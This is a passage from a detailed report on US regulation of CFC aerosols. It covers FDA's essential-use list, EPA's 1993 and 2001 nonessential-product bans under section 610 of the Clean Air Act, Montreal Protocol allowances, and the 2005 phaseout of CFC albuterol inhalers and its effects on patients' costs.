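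At first, FDA similarly refused to exempt a lidocaine mouth spray because nobody had explained why a dentist could not use a swab or an injection. It later accepted an anaesthetic entry limited to sprays with a cannula, which can reach the back of the throat. The limit kept the exemption to uses where a spray was most plausibly necessary and excluded those a swab could serve.

The last two additions came after the 1980s but used the 1978 procedure. FDA's final rule on the combined inhaler, *Chlorofluorocarbon Propellants in Self-Pressurized Containers; Addition to List of Essential Uses* (1996), granted a petition from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. The petition dated from 1992, according to its docket number, so the decision took nearly four years. Bryan Corporation petitioned for the talc in 1995, and on 1 March 1996 FDA proposed to grant the request in a notice with the same title.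 A successful petition therefore led to a proposal, public comment and a final rule, in addition to the ordinary review of the drug's safety and effectiveness.

### What a petition had to show

The 1978 ergotamine comment was a practical model for later petitioners because it covered other propellants, other treatments and the amount of gas.

Comparison with other forms of the drug mattered most. The maker of a nitroglycerin spray, for example, had to compare it with the tablets that patients already dissolved under the tongue. The tablets contain no CFC and act within minutes, so speed alone was a weak argument. But they lose strength once the bottle is opened, and patients with a dry mouth may have trouble dissolving them. Evidence of these problems would have shown a medical benefit rather than just a preference for spraying.

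Cromolyn was a harder case because patients could already inhale it as a dry powder from a capsule, without any propellant. FDA would have had good grounds to refuse the exemption if it had read "no technically feasible alternatives" as strictly as it had for the silicone spray. It presumably accepted that some patients, such as young children and people short of breath, could not inhale the powder well enough. That is a sensible reason, but it counts an alternative only if it works for every group of patients, whereas the test in the 1978 text is only whether one exists.

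The standard of proof was also lower than the one FDA proposed in 1999, which required "compelling evidence", enough to establish a claim "with reasonable scientific certainty". Under that proposal, a petitioner would have to evaluate every available alternative technology and explain in detail why each was unusable. The 1978 rule did not require such a survey, so a firm could succeed with a good explanation and some comparative data. FDA also came to distinguish between ordinary treatment and research. It noted, citing its reply to a petition from the drug company Biovail, that a device unsuitable for patients in general might be adequate in a trial, where doctors supervise its use.

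### Whether the list grew as FDA intended

The additions fit FDA's remark in 1978 that the list might be incomplete. No cosmetic, food or cleaning product was added, and nearly all the new entries named a single drug or drug combination.

New drugs could also become exempt without a petition. The original entries for inhaled steroids and adrenergic bronchodilators covered whole classes, so a firm with a new drug of either kind needed FDA's approval of the drug but not a new finding of need. By contrast, Boehringer Ingelheim had to petition for its combination of albuterol, an adrenergic bronchodilator, and ipratropium, even though the list already covered each drug separately. Firms therefore had to prove less when an entry was broad, and the broadest entries dated from 1978, when FDA had examined the alternatives least. In 1999, FDA proposed to end this difference by listing the drugs in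 these classes individually.

The more serious weakness was that the regulation, as FDA admitted in the same proposal, provided for adding products to the list but not for removing them. FDA could have amended the rule, but it had set no criteria for deciding when a use was no longer essential and no date for reviewing the list. Contraceptive foams, the rectal hydrocortisone, the antibiotic powder and the nitroglycerin spray were still on the list in 1999, although no firm was selling any of them with a CFC. Their exemptions would have allowed a firm to bring back a CFC version.

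### The incentive to find substitutes

The exemptions removed the most direct reason to reformulate. The maker of a listed inhaler could keep buying CFCs, while changing the propellant required new trials and another FDA review. A competitor that developed a CFC-free inhaler gained no protection from competition, because existing CFC products stayed legal. The rule did not require exempted firms to search for alternatives or report their attempts, and a permanent exemption made it cheaper to wait for someone else to do the research.

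Nasal steroids give some evidence against the stronger claim that exemption stopped innovation. Firms developed pumps for these drugs while the exemption applied, and by 1999 patients were widely using pumps and other alternatives. The exemption seems to have delayed the withdrawal of CFC sprays more than the introduction of alternatives. Makers still sold three steroids in CFC nasal sprays, although two of them, beclomethasone and triamcinolone, were also available without CFCs. FDA could have ended the exemption once pump supplies were adequate, which would have rewarded the firms that had switched.

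The comparison is less helpful for asthma inhalers. A pump that works in the nose does not make particles fine enough to reach the lungs, and in 1978 the chemical industry had no proven propellant to replace CFCs in an MDI. A deadline in the early 1980s might have sped up the research, but it might also have left patients without medicine. FDA could have reduced that risk by requiring progress reports and reviewing each entry every few years instead of setting a fixed end date. Some later changes in other products also had causes outside the list. The tax from 1990 and the end of nearly all American CFC production in January 1996 gave even exempted firms a reason to reformulate.

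## The ban on nonessential products after 1990

Some CFC cans sold in the 1980s needed no exemption because the 1978 rules banned CFCs only as propellants, and the gas in these cans did not count as one. EPA issued a wider ban in January 1993 and estimated in its preamble that exempted products and those outside the definition together used 9,870 tonnes of CFCs in 1988. That was about 2.5 percent of the country's use of the most destructive ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does. EPA did not say how much of the total came from products outside the definition.

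### What the 1978 definition had missed

In 1978 a gas was a propellant if it expelled a different material from its container. A CFC that did some other job in the can could therefore stay on the market:

| What the CFC did | Products |
|---|---|
| Made up the whole contents | Noise horns, dusters, freeze sprays |
| Served as an active ingredient | String confetti, skin chillers |
| Dissolved other ingredients or dirt | Cleaning sprays for electronic and photographic equipment, bandage adhesives and their removers |

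A noise horn is a can of compressed gas with a horn on top. The escaping gas makes the sound, and the can holds nothing else. Many boaters carried horns filled with CFC-12 because the Coast Guard required vessels of all sizes to have a noise-making signal. Dusters blow dirt off circuit boards and camera lenses, and freeze sprays chill a component so that a technician can find a fault. EPA also listed tyre inflators and pressurized drain openers among the legal products. EPA did not explain why the 1978 rule had missed them, but the gas itself probably inflates the tyre or clears the drain.

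EPA considered string confetti, better known as silly string, outside its 1978 ban because the CFC was also an active ingredient and "not exclusively" a propellant. The can held a plastic resin, a solvent and CFC-12, which foamed the resin into streamers and threw them a few feet. EPA's reasoning is hard to reconcile with its own definition, which did not contain the word "exclusively", since the gas did expel the resin. FDA had rejected the same argument for a menthol muscle spray. By 1993 EPA knew of no company still using CFCs in string confetti. Manufacturers had switched first to hydrocarbons and then, because of the fire risk, to hydrochlorofluorocarbon 22.

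### Section 610 of the Clean Air Act

President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 15 November 1990. The law sorts chemicals by ozone-depletion potential, the damage a chemical does to the ozone layer relative to CFC-11. Class I contains the CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. Class II contains the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which have potentials below 0.2.

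Section 610 required EPA to ban nonessential products that release a Class I chemical during manufacture, use, storage or disposal. Congress named some of them itself:

- plastic party streamers and noise horns propelled by CFCs;
- cleaning fluids containing CFCs for noncommercial electronic and photographic equipment.

Congress called the streamers and horns "propelled" by CFCs, although EPA had not counted the gas as a propellant in either. To add other products, EPA had to consider five factors: what people used the product for, whether technology offered substitutes "for such product and for such Class I substance", safety, health, and any other relevant factors. Congress did not rank the factors or set a minimum for any.

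EPA compared these factors with the criteria in its 1978 support document, which were the availability of alternatives, the product's economic importance, its importance for health and the environment, and the effect on quality of life if people lost it. In 1978, EPA could reject a request because an alternative existed, without deciding whether the product mattered. If no alternative existed, the product still had to bring an important benefit to society. Section 610 does not mention cost, but EPA counted it among the other relevant factors.

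Several commenters argued that Congress had meant to ban only frivolous products, because the products it named were frivolous. EPA agreed about party streamers but pointed out that noise horns are mainly safety devices. The agency also distinguished a nonessential product from a nonessential use of a chemical in a product. Foam cushions are useful, for example, but blowing the foam with a CFC is unnecessary if other gases work. This distinction is a good answer to the objection, and without it the law could have banned little more than novelties.

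Another commenter said that EPA could ban an extremely important product only if substitutes existed for both the product and the chemical. EPA replied that either kind of substitute was enough, because the law only required it to consider both kinds. The law's use of "and" gives the commenter some support. But Congress had banned CFC noise horns by name, and on the commenter's reading EPA could not have banned them as long as boaters needed horns, even after makers had found another gas.

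Section 610 also banned HCFCs in aerosols, other pressurized dispensers and most plastic foams from 1 January 1994. EPA could exempt an HCFC aerosol only if it was essential because of flammability or worker safety concerns and the only available alternative was a Class I chemical that was still legal in that product.

### The wording of the 1993 rule

The law gave EPA a year to write the rule for Class I products, but EPA published its proposal only in January 1992 and the final rule on 15 January 1993. The aerosol clause covers "any aerosol product or other pressurized dispenser" that "contains a chlorofluorocarbon", including household, industrial, automotive and pesticide products. It then lists eleven exceptions:

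| Excepted product | Limit |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Only those on FDA's essential-use list |
| Lubricants for making tablets and other medicines | None stated |
| Gauze bandage adhesives and removers | None stated |
| Skin-numbing and skin-chilling products | None stated |
| Lubricants, coatings and cleaners for electrical or electronic equipment | CFC-11, CFC-12 or CFC-113, as solvents only |
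| Lubricants, coatings and cleaners for aircraft maintenance | CFC-11 or CFC-113 only |
| Mould-release agents for plastics and rubber-like materials | CFC-11 or CFC-113 only |
| Sprays that clean and lubricate spinnerettes, the blocks through which factories spin synthetic fibre | CFC-114 only |
| Containers of CFCs for plasma etching, which cuts circuit lines into silicon | Use as a source of halogen ions |
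| Document preservation sprays | CFC-113 only |
| Red pepper bear repellents | CFC-113 only |

Four of EPA's seven exemptions from 1978 have no separate entry here: the mine warning devices, the flying-insect sprays, the diamond-grit spray and the military uses. EPA had found that the military sprays were mainly pesticides, specialty lubricants and maintenance products for aircraft and electronics, so the entries for electrical equipment and aircraft probably covered some of them.

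Most of the limits allowed a CFC as a solvent but not as a propellant. CFC-113 boils at about 48 °C, so it cannot pressurize a can at room temperature, and products that used it as a solvent needed another gas to drive the spray. EPA found that HCFCs, hydrocarbons and inert gases could do that. The entry for electrical equipment was unusual. A commenter said that some firms used CFC-12 as a solvent, and EPA allowed this if the manufacturer could clearly show that the CFC-12 was not a propellant. But CFC-12 raises the pressure in any can that holds it at room temperature, so few manufacturers could have shown that.

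Compared with the 1978 definitions, the 1993 wording changed nearly every element of the ban:

| Element | 1978 rules | 1993 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Any fully halogenated chlorofluoroalkane | Any CFC on the Class I list |
| Role of the chemical | Must expel a different material | No particular role; the can only has to contain it |
| Container | FDA: a self-pressurized container, alone or joined to the product's own. EPA: any container | Aerosol product or other pressurized dispenser |
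| Prohibited act | FDA: making, packing and first shipping the product. EPA: making the gas, filling cans and distributing bulk gas | Selling, distributing or offering the product in interstate commerce |
| Stock already in shops | Shops could sell it | Sales had to stop on the ban's effective date |
| Finished cans for export | Largely unrestricted | Same rules as domestic sales |

The chemicals hardly changed, but the word "contains" covered products that the 1978 definition had missed, such as horns, dusters and string confetti, whatever the CFC did in them. The 1993 wording also made an unforeseen product illegal unless it matched an exception, whereas in 1978 it had been legal if the gas fell outside the definition. Commenters wanted EPA to delete "including but not limited to" so that the ban would apply only to the subtypes it listed, but EPA kept the phrase because it could not be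 sure that it had found every subtype.

Section 610 prohibits sale and distribution, so the 1993 ban applied to shops as well as manufacturers. The section does not directly prohibit manufacture, but a firm has little reason to make cans it cannot sell. Goods that never cross a state line are outside the ban, though EPA required proof that all the components, equipment and labour also came from the same state. People could keep using products they had already bought.

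The products Congress had named were illegal from 16 February 1993. Until 17 January 1994, shops could still sell existing stock of the products EPA had chosen, because the makers could not have known for certain that EPA would ban them. EPA also thought that taking back small cans would achieve little, because recovering the CFC from them was difficult and expensive.

Sellers of cleaning fluids had to post a sign in the shop and require proof that the buyer was a business, such as a document with an employer identification number. EPA had proposed that shops record every sale, but dropped the idea after more than 60 commenters called it burdensome. Violators faced penalties of up to $25,000 a sale. In 1978 EPA had no such check on who bought the exempted electrical cleaners.

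### Refrigerant cans and bear spray

One commenter pointed out that "other pressurized dispenser" could include the containers in which suppliers ship gases. The ambiguous case was a 12-ounce can of CFC-12 for recharging a car's air conditioner. The can is under pressure and dispenses a CFC, so the ban would have covered it if read literally.

EPA decided that a can of CFC-12 refrigerant was a bulk container, which stores or transports a chemical that must be moved into other equipment before it can do its job. A mechanic transfers the CFC-12 to a car's air conditioner, where it does the cooling, and throws the can away. EPA said that any other reading would have had a "devastating and unintended impact" on the refrigeration industry. A duster holding the same gas was a dispenser because the gas does its work as it leaves the can. The distinction also makes environmental sense, since all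 the gas in a duster escapes at once, while much of the refrigerant stays sealed in the car until something leaks.

EPA defined a product as "an item or category of items manufactured from raw or recycled materials" that performs a function or task. When it issued its rule on HCFC products in December 1993, EPA said more simply that the ban covered manufactured products but not bulk containers.

The words "category of items" were more controversial, and several commenters said that EPA should judge individual products, not whole groups. EPA answered that the chemicals had hundreds of thousands of end uses and that Congress had itself banned HCFC aerosols as a group. It therefore declared all CFC aerosols nonessential and then considered requests for exceptions, which was probably the only way it could have finished. Section 610 seems to require EPA to find a product nonessential before banning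 it, but this method left each manufacturer to show that its product deserved an exception.

A maker of red pepper spray for use against bears sent such a request. Its spray used CFC-113 to carry the pepper some distance and keep it in the air as a cloud long enough to affect a charging bear. The maker argued that no available substitute could do this, and that CFC-113 was nonflammable, nontoxic and compatible with the pepper.

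EPA accepted the argument for sprays used against bears but not for those used against people. Several firms already sold CFC-free sprays for defence against human attackers, using methyl chloroform, dimethyl ether or water-based mixtures, but nobody had proved that such a formula worked against bears. The company also marketed its spray for use against people, so it could legally sell the same contents as bear repellent but not for self-defence. Because the ban did not cover use, a buyer who used the bear repellent on a human attacker would not have broken the rule.

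Defining the exception by the intended target was reasonable. A failed test against a grizzly could kill someone, and the quantity of CFC was probably small. EPA excepted other small uses for similar reasons. The maker of the spinnerette spray used about 9,000 pounds of CFC-114 a year, and document preservation sprays used less than 10,000 pounds of CFCs. Small quantities had not been enough to justify an exemption in 1978, and they were not EPA's stated reason in 1993. For both sprays, EPA relied on the lack of a proven alternative solvent. In plasma etching, the process destroyed virtually all the CFC, and converting would have cost several million dollars per facility.

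### Why EPA banned aerosols but not refrigerators

In November 1992, while EPA was finishing the rule, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end nearly all CFC production by 1996. A ban on particular products would then matter for only about two years, and EPA concluded that it should ban little beyond what the law required. It left out refrigeration and most solvents because it could not yet show that substitutes were available for every use. It believed that using CFC-11 to expand cured tobacco was nonessential, but it did not ban that use because it had not proposed to do so.

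EPA also left halon fire extinguishers for homes out of the ban. It thought adequate substitutes existed in most situations, but expected a steep rise in the halon tax and the end of halon production to stop sales anyway. In 2001 EPA wrote that the 1993 rule had banned these extinguishers, but the rule's text contradicts this.

EPA included aerosols chiefly because of the HCFC ban due in January 1994. If HCFC sprays became illegal while CFC sprays stayed legal, a manufacturer might go back to CFCs, which were more harmful. Commenters replied that market forces would prevent this. EPA agreed that such a switch was unlikely in most products but wanted to rule it out.

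The law tied the two bans together, so EPA could allow an HCFC spray only where a Class I chemical was still legal. This put firms that had switched early from CFCs to HCFCs at a disadvantage. According to EPA, some of them had not asked for a CFC exception, perhaps because they did not know they would need one. These included the makers of aircraft pesticides and of the sprays welders use against spatter. EPA discussed reopening the CFC list, which would have meant allowing a CFC in a product that no longer used one. It eventually allowed HCFCs in aircraft pesticides.

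### What the 2001 reconsideration changed

EPA proposed changes to the ban in June 1999 and issued the final rule on 15 November 2001. By then firms could no longer make CFCs for most purposes, and a separate EPA programme had published lists of acceptable substitutes. EPA also reasoned that if most of an industry had stopped using a CFC, its continued use there was probably nonessential. The ban therefore mostly followed changes the market had already made. Nine of the ten comments EPA received generally supported the changes to the ban.

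EPA decided to remove five aerosol exceptions because it believed substitutes were available:

- gauze bandage adhesives and removers;
- skin-numbing and skin-chilling products;
- lubricants for making tablets;
- containers for plasma etching;
- bear repellents.

Skin chillers kept their exception longest because of their cooling effect. FDA had excluded the pure CFC versions from its 1978 ban. In a comment on EPA's 1992 proposal, a manufacturer argued that the suggested replacement would chill skin to between −26 and −30 °C and cause frostbite, and EPA postponed a decision until FDA approved an alternative. No comments on the 2001 changes to aerosols opposed removing the exception.

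EPA kept the exceptions for electrical equipment, aircraft maintenance, mould release, spinnerettes and document preservation without finding that these products still needed CFCs. It kept them because parallel exceptions for HCFC sprays depended on the CFC use being legal, a condition Congress had written to restrict HCFC sprays. EPA planned to reconsider both sets of exceptions together.

The 2001 rule also banned the sale of refrigerators and air conditioners with a Class I refrigerant and extended the foam ban to all plastic foams. Two commenters asked EPA to relax the foam ban. One, a firm that made foam parts for aircraft, wanted to use up its remaining CFC-11 in case its new process ran into trouble. EPA refused because the firm had already said that alternatives existed. However, under *Temporary exemptions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, companies may still sell such parts for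 commercial aircraft if the maker finished and stocked them by 14 January 2002.

NASA asked EPA to exempt CFC-blown foam in any application associated with space vehicles. Its proposed definition of a space vehicle included mock-ups, moulds, tooling and equipment for transport and storage. NASA had supplied evidence about only one foam, which insulated the space shuttle's external tank, and said it had found no replacement despite extensive efforts. EPA adopted the definition but limited the exception to foam blown with CFC-11 for the thermal protection of external tanks. It said a broader exception might have covered foams that already had suitable substitutes.

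### Section 82.66 today

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonessential Class I products and exceptions*, section 82.66 of title 40, still bans any aerosol or pressurized dispenser containing a CFC unless an exception applies. Six exceptions remain:

| Excepted product | CFCs allowed |
|---|---|
| Medical devices on FDA's essential-use list | Not specified |
| Lubricants, coatings and cleaners for electrical or electronic equipment | CFC-11, CFC-12 or CFC-113 as solvent |
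| Lubricants, coatings and cleaners for aircraft maintenance | CFC-11 or CFC-113 as solvent |
| Mould-release agents for plastics and rubber-like materials | CFC-11 or CFC-113 as solvent, CFC-12 as propellant |
| Spinnerette sprays | CFC-114 as solvent, CFC-12 as propellant |
| Document preservation sprays | CFC-113 as solvent; CFC-12 as propellant for thick or tightly bound books and coated or dense paper |

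The last three entries allow CFC-12 as a propellant, which EPA had refused to allow in January 1993. EPA's exceptions for HCFC propellants cover the same three products, with the same restriction to thick books and dense paper. EPA probably widened the CFC entries to make the HCFC exceptions lawful.

The rest of the section bans party streamers and noise horns propelled by CFCs, cleaning fluids sold to noncommercial buyers, plastic foams made with Class I chemicals, and air conditioners and refrigerators containing those chemicals. It still exempts foam for the space shuttle's external tanks, although the shuttle last flew in 2011. A final entry bans polyurethane foam systems that contain any CFC. The 2001 rule added only the air conditioners and refrigerators, so EPA probably added this entry in 2020, when it last amended the section.

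The ban still matters after the end of CFC production because old stocks remain. As EPA noted in the Federal Register (2001), firms can use stocks made before the 1996 phaseout for any purpose that the nonessential-products rules do not expressly ban. A mould-release spray propelled by old CFC-12 would apparently still be legal to sell. The medical exception is the only one whose scope another agency controls. When FDA takes a drug off its essential-use list, the CFC version also loses its exemption under section 82.66.

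## The withdrawal of the inhaler exemptions, 1987–2026

Makers of inhalers on FDA's essential-use list could legally sell them but still needed a supply of propellant. In 1978 propellant was easy to get, because EPA let producers make as much CFC as the exempted users wanted. The Montreal Protocol later limited that supply. According to FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005), which ended the exemption for the most common asthma inhaler, the United States first committed to halving its production and consumption of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. The treaty lets its members, called parties, tighten the limits without negotiating a new agreement, and they did so as evidence of ozone loss grew. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they agreed that developed countries would stop making and importing CFCs on 1 January 1996, except for quantities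 that the parties themselves judged necessary for essential uses.

FDA's list allowed an inhaler maker to sell its product, but after that date the maker also needed permission to buy newly made CFCs. The parties had to accept the use as essential, and EPA had to give the maker a share of the approved quantity.

In a Federal Register rule (2002), FDA illustrated how the Montreal Protocol and the Clean Air Act fitted together with the example of party streamers made with recycled or stockpiled CFCs. The Protocol did not affect the company making them, because no new gas had been produced or imported, but the Clean Air Act still banned the streamers. Conversely, an inhaler maker could have a product that was legal to sell but no gas to put in it. FDA warned that its essential-use listing did not guarantee a supply.

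### The Protocol's test and the yearly allowances

The parties adopted their own test at Copenhagen, as Decision IV/25. A use of a controlled chemical qualifies as essential under the Protocol only if it meets two conditions:

- it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life;
- there are "no available technically and economically feasible alternatives or substitutes" that are acceptable for health and the environment.

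Even for essential uses, the decision lets the parties allow new CFC production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, and only if stockpiled or recycled gas cannot meet the need.

FDA's 1978 test required a substantial public benefit and the absence of technically feasible alternatives. Decision IV/25 is stricter about need because it requires a use to be necessary, not just substantially beneficial. It is more lenient about alternatives because a substitute that works but costs too much does not count. It also limits how long an exemption lasts, and a later decision set the term at one year. Listings under the 1978 rule had no end date.

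Each year the United States told the parties how much CFC it needed for each essential use and why, usually about two years ahead. The parties could decide by a two-thirds vote but had always reached consensus. From 1994 they approved American requests for inhalers that treat asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking. EPA then divided the quantity among companies as essential-use allowances. It explained in its Federal Register rule for 2002 that an allowance let the holder obtain a specific quantity of the chemical only for the designated purpose.

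EPA gave allowances only for an "essential MDI", which had to treat asthma or COPD and be essential under the Protocol. An inhaler sold in the United States also needed FDA's approval and a place on FDA's list. A product on the list could still be ineligible for allowances. The sterile talc that FDA listed in 1996, for example, treats neither disease, so its maker presumably had to rely on old stocks of CFC.

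FDA calculated that generic albuterol inhalers used about 1,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, since Americans bought about 48 million of them annually and each contained about 21 grams. Adding 20 percent for manufacturing losses and unusable batches, as firms did when they requested allowances, brought the total to about 1,200 tonnes, or about 0.1 percent of world CFC consumption in 1986.

As inhalers changed propellant, the maximum amount of CFCs that the parties authorized for all American inhalers fell from 385 tonnes in 2008 to 282 tonnes in 2009 and 92 tonnes in 2010. EPA allocated less than these amounts because companies still had stocks to use up. Setting the quantities every year was laborious. In February 2005, with the year already under way, EPA had to supplement its proposal for that year's allowances because it had published a wrong quantity.

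### A way off FDA's list

The 1978 rule had no procedure for removing essential uses. In March 1997, FDA published an early notice of its plans to add one and received almost 10,000 comments. It changed its approach, proposed a new rule in 1999 and issued the final version on 24 July 2002.

The new section 2.125 covered any food, drug, device or cosmetic in an aerosol or other pressurized dispenser that releases an ozone-depleting substance. It no longer mattered whether the substance was a propellant. FDA now called an unlisted product "nonessential" instead of adulterated or misbranded, which tied its list directly to section 610 of the Clean Air Act.

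FDA also replaced the two broad entries for inhaled steroids and adrenergic bronchodilators with a list of individual active moieties, the parts of drug molecules responsible for their effects. Two commenters wanted FDA to decide product by product, and one asked it to wait until firms stopped selling a CFC product before removing its exemption. FDA refused because some companies would never find reformulating worth the cost, so the promised US phaseout might never be completed.

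FDA removed the four entries for products no longer sold with CFCs, such as contraceptive foams. It reasoned that if no company found enough demand to sell a product, the use was probably not essential. It also removed nasal steroids, because patients were already widely using pumps, and gave firms a year to sell their remaining stock.

For drugs still on sale with CFCs, FDA had to find that substitutes met four conditions:

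| Condition | What FDA would examine |
|---|---|
| A CFC-free product with the same active moiety, route and medical use, and about the same convenience | Portability, preparation before use, and the effort and dexterity needed |
| Enough supply | Present and planned production capacity, and usually more than one factory if the CFC product came from more than one |
| Adequate experience in the United States after marketing | Reliability, side effects and acceptance outside controlled trials, with foreign data as support |
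| Patients who medically need the CFC product are adequately served | Safety, effectiveness, available strengths, groups with special needs, and price |

FDA required one substitute if the CFC versions of a drug had only one new drug application (NDA) between them, and at least two substitutes if they had two or more. FDA wrote in one passage of the preamble that these substitutes also had to have more than one NDA, but in another that two strengths approved under a single NDA could be enough.

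FDA originally proposed requiring at least a year of experience with a new inhaler after it went on the market. Commenters pointed out that the right amount depended on how long people had used the product abroad, so FDA required "adequate" data instead. A new inhaler can pass its trials and still cause problems when millions of people use it, carry it in a pocket or forget to clean it. Trials may also include few children or elderly patients.

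Convenience had not been enough to win an exemption in 1978, but under the 2002 rule a substitute that was much less convenient could not replace a listed inhaler. The two positions are compatible, since patients are less likely to take a medicine that is awkward to carry or use. However, products already on the list now had an advantage over new applicants.

FDA also agreed to consider whether a high price made a substitute "effectively unavailable" to some patients. It did not say what price would be too high or how many patients would have to be unable to pay.

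FDA could not use the four conditions to remove a drug from the essential-use list if nobody had reformulated it, so it added another route. From January 2005, it could propose removing such a drug if the use no longer met the new, stricter criteria for listing, which required compelling evidence of technical barriers and of a health benefit that patients could not otherwise obtain. FDA first had to consult an advisory committee and invite public comment, but it did not need a direct replacement with the same active moiety.

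One commenter asked for a procedure to restore an exemption if a replacement failed. FDA answered that anyone could petition to restore it. The petitioner would have to meet the same strict criteria, so restoring an exemption would have been much harder than keeping one.

### The albuterol decision of 2005

Albuterol opens the airways within minutes, and many patients carry it to use during an attack. FDA approved the first two albuterol inhalers, Ventolin and Proventil, in 1981, under the broad 1978 entry for adrenergic bronchodilators. It approved the first generic version in 1995. By 2004 Americans were buying about 50 million albuterol inhalers a year, and about 96 percent were generics or brand-name inhalers relabelled and sold as generics.

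By then, two brands had changed propellant. 3M made Proventil HFA, on sale since 1996, and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began selling Ventolin HFA in February 2002. Both used HFA-134a, a hydrofluoroalkane, which contains no chlorine and does not harm the ozone layer. In January 2003 a coalition of patient and professional groups petitioned FDA to take albuterol off the list.

Decision XV/5 of the treaty parties barred a developed country from getting CFCs for essential uses from autumn 2005 unless it had submitted a plan by that summer. The plan had to include a specific date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for albuterol inhalers. On 4 April 2005, FDA published its rule, which set the date as 31 December 2008.

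Because CFC albuterol inhalers were sold under several new drug applications, FDA needed two substitutes before it could withdraw their exemption. It did not count a third inhaler, from IVAX, because that product had been on sale only since December 2004 and its record was too short. Nobody disputed that the other two contained the same drug for the same uses as the CFC inhalers, or that there was adequate experience with them.

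Patients complained about convenience. One commenter said that Ventolin HFA took more force to press, but FDA found only one such complaint among about 20 people who had used the new inhalers. Another objected that users had to prime the inhaler by spraying it into the air after two weeks without use. Some CFC inhalers needed this after four days and others after four weeks. A third could no longer check whether the canister was empty by seeing if it floated in water, a common test that FDA said was inaccurate and could damage the inhaler.

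Supply was a bigger problem. GSK was making only about 300,000 Ventolin HFA inhalers a year for a market of 50 million. GSK and 3M each expected to be able to make 30 million a year by the end of 2005, and they asked FDA to end the exemption then. FDA refused because the companies had given no construction schedules or training plans, and a shortage could have forced it to postpone the ban after firms had already closed their CFC production lines. Patients and doctors might then have ignored the next deadline.

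The extra three years also gave shops time to sell their stock. FDA could not set separate dates for manufacturers and pharmacies, because section 610 would ban interstate sales as soon as the use became nonessential. It also saw no way to keep a reserve of CFC inhalers for emergencies. It wrote that under the Clean Air Act a use "is either essential or it is not". FDA could therefore protect patients mainly by choosing a late date.

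### The price of the substitutes

The most serious objection was that the rule would remove cheap generics while patents still protected the new inhalers. FDA expected the following effects:

| Effect | FDA's estimate in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Average retail price, all buyers | From $13.53 for a CFC generic to $39.47 |
| Price for people paying cash | From $19.13 to $46.32 |
| Extra cost to an uninsured patient | About $95 a year, for four inhalers |
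| Extra spending by patients and insurers | About $1.2 billion a year |
| Inhalers that people would no longer buy | 300,000 to 900,000 a year |
| CFC emissions prevented | About 1,200 tonnes a year |

The two largest figures imply about $1 million in extra spending for each tonne of CFC. FDA pointed out that most of this was a transfer from buyers to drug companies, not a cost to society. That is correct as accounting, but uninsured patients still had to pay the extra themselves. FDA accepted that higher prices might harm some people's health but said it could not measure how much.

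The new propellant accounts for little of the increase. FDA found that in 2003 manufacturers charged about $29 to $30 for the leading albuterol HFA inhalers in the United States, but between $3.30 and $6.40 for very similar products in France, Germany and Britain, where governments controlled prices. A phaseout could therefore have cost American patients much less under different patent or pricing rules, which neither FDA nor EPA had the power to write.

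Several commenters asked FDA to wait for generic HFA inhalers. The patents that FDA listed would expire between 2009 and 2017, and nobody could say when a competitor would succeed. FDA answered that patients could be adequately served without generics. GSK had promised 2 million free inhalers and 3 million $10 coupons each year, and both GSK and Schering-Plough, which marketed 3M's inhaler, ran programmes for people on low incomes.

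FDA's analysis suggests that the samples and coupons would do little for the uninsured. The agency cited one study in which patients received 54 percent of free drug samples and 9 percent of those patients had no insurance. At that rate, about 96,000 of GSK's 2 million inhalers would reach uninsured people, who bought about 5 million generic albuterol inhalers a year. FDA thought the programmes could become a safety net if the companies expanded them and targeted them better, but it could not require this.

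FDA also argued that an early date would reward the firms that had developed CFC-free inhalers and encourage others to invest in similar technology. This argument was a reasonable answer to the weak incentives under the 1978 rule, but the reward was large. The companies claimed to have spent between $250 million and $400 million on new inhalers and devices for the world market. On FDA's estimate, extra spending on albuterol in the United States would exceed $400 million within about four months.

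Some commenters doubted that such a small release mattered. One quoted an international assessment finding that further cuts in production allowances would improve the ozone layer only slightly. FDA itself put the saving at a small fraction of 1 percent of world emissions, but replied that Congress had asked it to decide whether a use was essential, not how much good its removal would do. It also feared that other countries would delay their own phaseouts if the United States kept selling CFC inhalers once substitutes were available. This second argument was probably its best, because the treaty depended mainly on each country enforcing its own commitments.

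### What happened to costs and use

The main study of the withdrawal's effects is *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban* (Jena, Ho and colleagues, 2015). It analysed private insurance records from 2004 to 2010 for 109,428 adults and 37,281 children with asthma. It measured what patients paid, how many filled prescriptions for albuterol inhalers, and how often they needed hospital, emergency or outpatient care.

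Patients' average out-of-pocket payment per inhaler prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, an increase of more than 80 percent. HealthDay's *Chlorofluorocarbon Ban Tied to Sharp Rise in Inhaler Cost* (2015) reported that it had fallen to $21 by the end of 2010. Because insurance covered part of the price, these payments rose by less in dollars than the full retail price.

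The researchers estimated how cost affected use from the average payment in each person's insurance plan, adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. Each additional $10 in average payment lowered use by about 0.9 percentage points among adults and 0.5 points among children. Most patients switched to the new inhalers. According to MDedge's medical news report *Albuterol costs soared after CFC inhaler ban*, the ban did not appear to affect rates of hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma.

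Jena and colleagues found a small fall in use among insured patients, a group FDA had left out of its forecast. FDA had based its estimate of 300,000 to 900,000 fewer inhalers a year on price-sensitive buyers without insurance, and had been unable to predict how insurers would change their charges. The study cannot show what happened to the uninsured, who faced the largest cost increases, and Jena and colleagues called for further research on them. Other changes in asthma treatment between 2004 and 2010 could also have affected use, although the comparison by plan cost makes it less likely that they explain the whole result.

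After the ban on CFC inhalers, families with the same medicine and diagnosis could pay different amounts, depending partly on their insurer. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* compared children aged 4 to 17 in four health plans. When brand-name inhalers replaced the generic CFC ones, two of the plans raised patients' charges and the other two kept charging the generic rate.

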